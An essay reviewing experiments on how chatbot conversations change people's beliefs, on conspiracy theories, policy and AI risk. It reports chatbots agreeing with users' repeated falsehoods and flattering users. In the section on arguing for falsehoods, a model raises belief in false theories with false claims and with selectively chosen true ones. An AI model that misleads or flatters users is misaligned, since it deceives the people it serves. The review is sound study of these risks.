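Most of the evidence comes from studies of beliefs that are almost certainly false. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A randomly chosen control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

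Confidence fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return toward their original confidence. Few studies of belief change do as well on the third test, which is whether a change persists in private and after a delay.

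These exact figures need some caution. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The effect is probably real, though. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 and 1,346 people, and they still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

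These conversations predictably lowered belief, which would normally count against them on the first test. But here the mistake was in people's starting beliefs. Nobody can say that a person who starts with a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe is mistaken.

### Taking away the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations worked. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to different versions:

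| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard: argues with evidence | 10.9 |
| Aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Gives much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| Presents the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warns people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The version without facts still told people that their theory was false. If people had lowered their ratings mainly to please the researchers, this version should have worked about as well as the others, but it had only a third of the standard effect. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

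These results are among the best evidence that people can pass the second test by responding to the quality of the arguments. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people whether their friends and family believed the theory. Belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group even among the quarter of people who reported the most support. But the researchers measured belief right after the conversation, before people had talked to those friends and family again.

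A single tailored message had about four fifths of the effect of the full conversation. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) also found that chatbots did about as well as fixed text. But in the Penn State experiment on the football coach, a live discussion changed far more votes than a written summary of the arguments. The subjects and texts were very different, but the difference in results suggests that the people in the room at Penn State had considerable influence beyond their arguments.

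The believers followed the evidence, but they changed their minds less than it warranted. If we treat their ratings as probabilities, the standard conversation lowered them from 80.5% to 69.6%. A drop of that size would be right if the evidence were only 1.8 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The evidence against most popular conspiracy theories is far stronger than that.

### Person or machine?

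If a chatbot changes people's beliefs only through its arguments, the effect shouldn't depend on whether people think a human wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", though all were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% wrote about their partner as a human and 21% suspected an AI. After the conversation, the researchers measured belief only once, immediately.

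A later experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories contradicts this. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), the same model, with the same instructions, wrote the arguments whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence fell by 13.8 points more than in the control group when people thought they were talking to a human, and by 7.9 points more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Ballot and colleagues had expected people to be more open to a machine, because they would have less fear of losing face.

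So participants' belief that their partner was human may have added about six points that had nothing to do with the arguments. They may have wanted to please the "human", but they also rated it as more neutral, and it's reasonable to give more weight to a source that seems impartial. The six-point gap may also be an overestimate, because Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would make that group look more persuadable.

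A debate experiment suggests the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions for ten minutes against either a person or GPT-4, without telling them which. When people believed their opponent was an AI, their odds of agreeing more with it afterwards were 37% higher than when they believed it was human. Salvi and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were so good.

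Boissin's and Ballot's teams assigned the labels at random, so their results are better evidence of the labels' effects. The results differ, perhaps because people are warier of AI when the subject is health, or because they had become warier of AI in general by the second study. People might be especially wary of an AI's opinion about AI catastrophe.

### Using deliberative polls as a standard

Researchers know which way beliefs in conspiracy theories ought to move, but they don't know this for opinions on policy. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) therefore used deliberative polls as the standard in *DeliberationBench*. They take it as a sign that a chatbot's influence is good if talking to it moves opinion in the same direction as a weekend of balanced reading and moderated discussion.

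The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The topics covered 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers didn't tell the chatbots to persuade anyone.

The average shifts on the proposals tended to go in the same direction as those in the polls. If there were no real link, a link this strong would appear about 2% of the time for the questions on American politics and 1% of the time for those on AI chatbots. People who talked about travel showed no such link. These percentages are evidence that the two sets of shifts are related, but they don't measure how closely.

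However, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after the chatbot conversations it hardly changed. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the travel group. One explanation is that information shifts the average opinion, but people converge only when they talk to each other, either because they learn from one another or because they want to agree. Hewitt and colleagues suggest another explanation, that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear.

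Some evidence suggests that chatbots give in to users. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Ruth may drift toward the group's view when she talks with friends, but a chatbot may start agreeing with her, and she could mistake that for independent support.

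Deliberative polls are also a doubtful standard for good influence. The room people are assigned to and the organisers' choice of topic and materials may affect the outcome. Participants in Meta's 2023 poll became more positive about AI, so by this standard a chatbot that had the same effect on its users would be a good influence, whether or not the optimism was justified.

A match could even arise because the models learned from the same articles and reports as the people who wrote the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the polls can't be free of bias and that a chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a poll does. They also advise against training models to match the polls. The method seems most useful for flagging cases that need investigation, such as a company's chatbot moving opinion in the company's favour when a poll moved it the opposite way. A match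 is only mildly reassuring, and on AI catastrophe there is no deliberative poll to compare with.

### Arguing for falsehoods

If people respond to facts, what happens when the facts are wrong? Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. In the first three experiments they used versions of GPT-4o, and another AI system with internet access checked its claims:

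| | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims | Change in belief, arguing for | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | 11.8% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard model | −12.9 | 4.5% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | −11.0 | 4.0% | +4.6 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, although about 91% of them were false. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. They seem to have responded to claims that looked like evidence, whether or not the claims were true. The good result in *Just the Facts* therefore depended on the chatbot being mostly accurate.

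Very large changes of belief were, however, more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. So if a chatbot is equally likely to argue either side, a very large change of mind is about 2.3 times as likely to come from the case against as from the case for. Such a change is useful evidence that the chatbot argued for the truth, but much weaker evidence than it would seem to someone who felt completely convinced.

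Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to mislead by about two thirds. But belief in mostly false theories still rose by 4.6 points, even though few of the model's claims were false. A chatbot, like a person, can mislead with true statements by leaving out other true ones.

The researchers also used a second conversation to correct the false claims, which lowered people's belief below its starting level. The correction always came last, and people learned at the same time that the first chatbot had misled them. The researchers would also have to try the two conversations in the opposite order to find out whether people were persuaded by the better arguments or by whoever spoke last.

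### Who chooses the arguments?

A friend who worries about AI usually says so, but a chatbot's leanings are harder to see, and AI companies have an interest in what people believe about AI risk. A company may gain if customers think its products are safe, or if governments think AI is so dangerous that only a few experienced companies should build it. The six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects, which is some evidence against one company steering its users, though all six could share the same slant.

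Chatbots can also give their own estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their estimate of about 10% falls between the median (5%) and average (16.2%) of the estimates AI researchers gave in 2023. Because the models learned from much the same writing, the same 10% figure from five chatbots would be closer to one summary of that writing than to five opinions, though Ruth might find it impressive if they all gave her that figure.

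A chatbot's conversational style can also be a form of social influence, without any group involved. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information is wrong.

### A chatbot that argues about AI catastrophe

There seems to be no published randomised experiment in which a chatbot discusses AI catastrophe. The nearest thing is a chatbot that campaigners built to persuade people of the danger and described in *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025). Users can rate its answers on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". Some gave it zero because they already agreed. Mikhail Samin, who works on the chatbot, was most concerned that users who leave ratings may not be typical.

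One critic called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied by quoting a conversation in which the critic had asked it how many machine-learning experts think doom is more likely than not. The chatbot had answered that no representative survey has found that a majority do, and that most surveys give much lower figures. That answer was fair, but many users would never have asked the question.

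A better test would randomly assign people to one of five conversations: a strong case for danger, a strong case against it, a weak case for danger, a bare statement that the danger is high, or a chat about travel. Worried and sceptical experts could agree beforehand on which arguments are weak. They would probably agree that AI Impacts' argument about music is. The bare statement would show how much people simply defer to a chatbot. If the strong and weak cases for danger had the same effect, people wouldn't be responding to the quality of the argument.

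The travel group matters more here than in other experiments because the chatbot is an example of the technology under discussion. Someone who hears a very good argument that AI is harmless may be alarmed that a machine could produce it. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues found in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* that a short chat didn't change how people felt about AI in general, but they used a much weaker model in April 2023.

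Participants should give their estimates both as percentages and as "1 in X", since the format alone can change an answer enormously. A different team should ask for the estimates again two months later. Participants should also forecast some AI developments that will resolve within a year, so that researchers can see which conversations made people more accurate. Independent researchers could use models from several AI companies and publish every transcript to limit the companies' influence.

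The experiment would have to be large. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, tested most versions of the conversation on about 130 people each, and could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points from the standard version. If estimates of AI catastrophe vary about as much as the beliefs in that study, detecting a difference half that size would take roughly 750 people in each of the five groups, or 3,750 in all. That is slightly fewer than took part in DeliberationBench.
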